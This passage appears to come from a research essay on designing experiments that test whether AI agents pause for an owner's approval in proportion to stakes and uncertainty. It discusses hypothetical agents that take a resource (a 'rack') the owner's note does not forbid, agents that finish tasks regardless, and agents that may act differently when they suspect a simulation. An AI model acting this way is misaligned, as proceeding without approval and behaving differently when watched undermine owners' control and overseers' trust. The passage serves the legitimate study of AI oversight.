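| The note gets vaguer, but the rack helps every project | No change | Waits more often | No change |
| The owner takes longer to reply | Waits less often | No change | No change |

An agent that never waits in any version may have learned to finish tasks without interruption, or it may assume that whatever the note doesn't forbid is allowed. Adding a sentence that forbids taking the rack would help distinguish these explanations. An agent that assumed it was allowed to take the rack should now leave it alone, while one that has learned to finish regardless might still take it.

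The tasks would have to be unlike anything in the agent's training. OpenAI's confirmation policy requires approval for purchases, which often have higher stakes than other actions, so a model that only follows the policy could appear to respond to stakes. A better test would include trivial purchases that every likely user would want, and unfamiliar actions that no rule mentions but that would badly harm some users. The agent should also have equal reason to suspect a simulation in every version.

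Even if an agent clearly responded to the stakes, we couldn't infer its probabilities from that. Suppose an agent starts waiting for an answer when the possible loss $L$ reaches 250. It might give the harmful case a probability of 2% and count the delay as a loss of 5, or it might give it 20% and count the delay as a loss of 50. Either way, the expected loss from going ahead equals the loss from waiting when $L$ is 250. The difference matters for decisions about acquiring power, because the first agent could easily lose its small remaining doubt, while the second might start asking if people replied faster.

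The researchers who simulated obedient robots in 2017 knew their robots' beliefs because they had programmed them, and the network in *AssistanceZero* outputs its probabilities directly. An experimenter can ask a language model for its probabilities, as Dong and colleagues do, but the model may not use those numbers when deciding whether to act. The experimenter can check this by adding evidence to the owner's note that makes the film more likely. If the stated probability doubles from 2% to 4%, and the delay still counts as 5, an agent that uses that probability should start waiting at a loss of 125 instead of 250.
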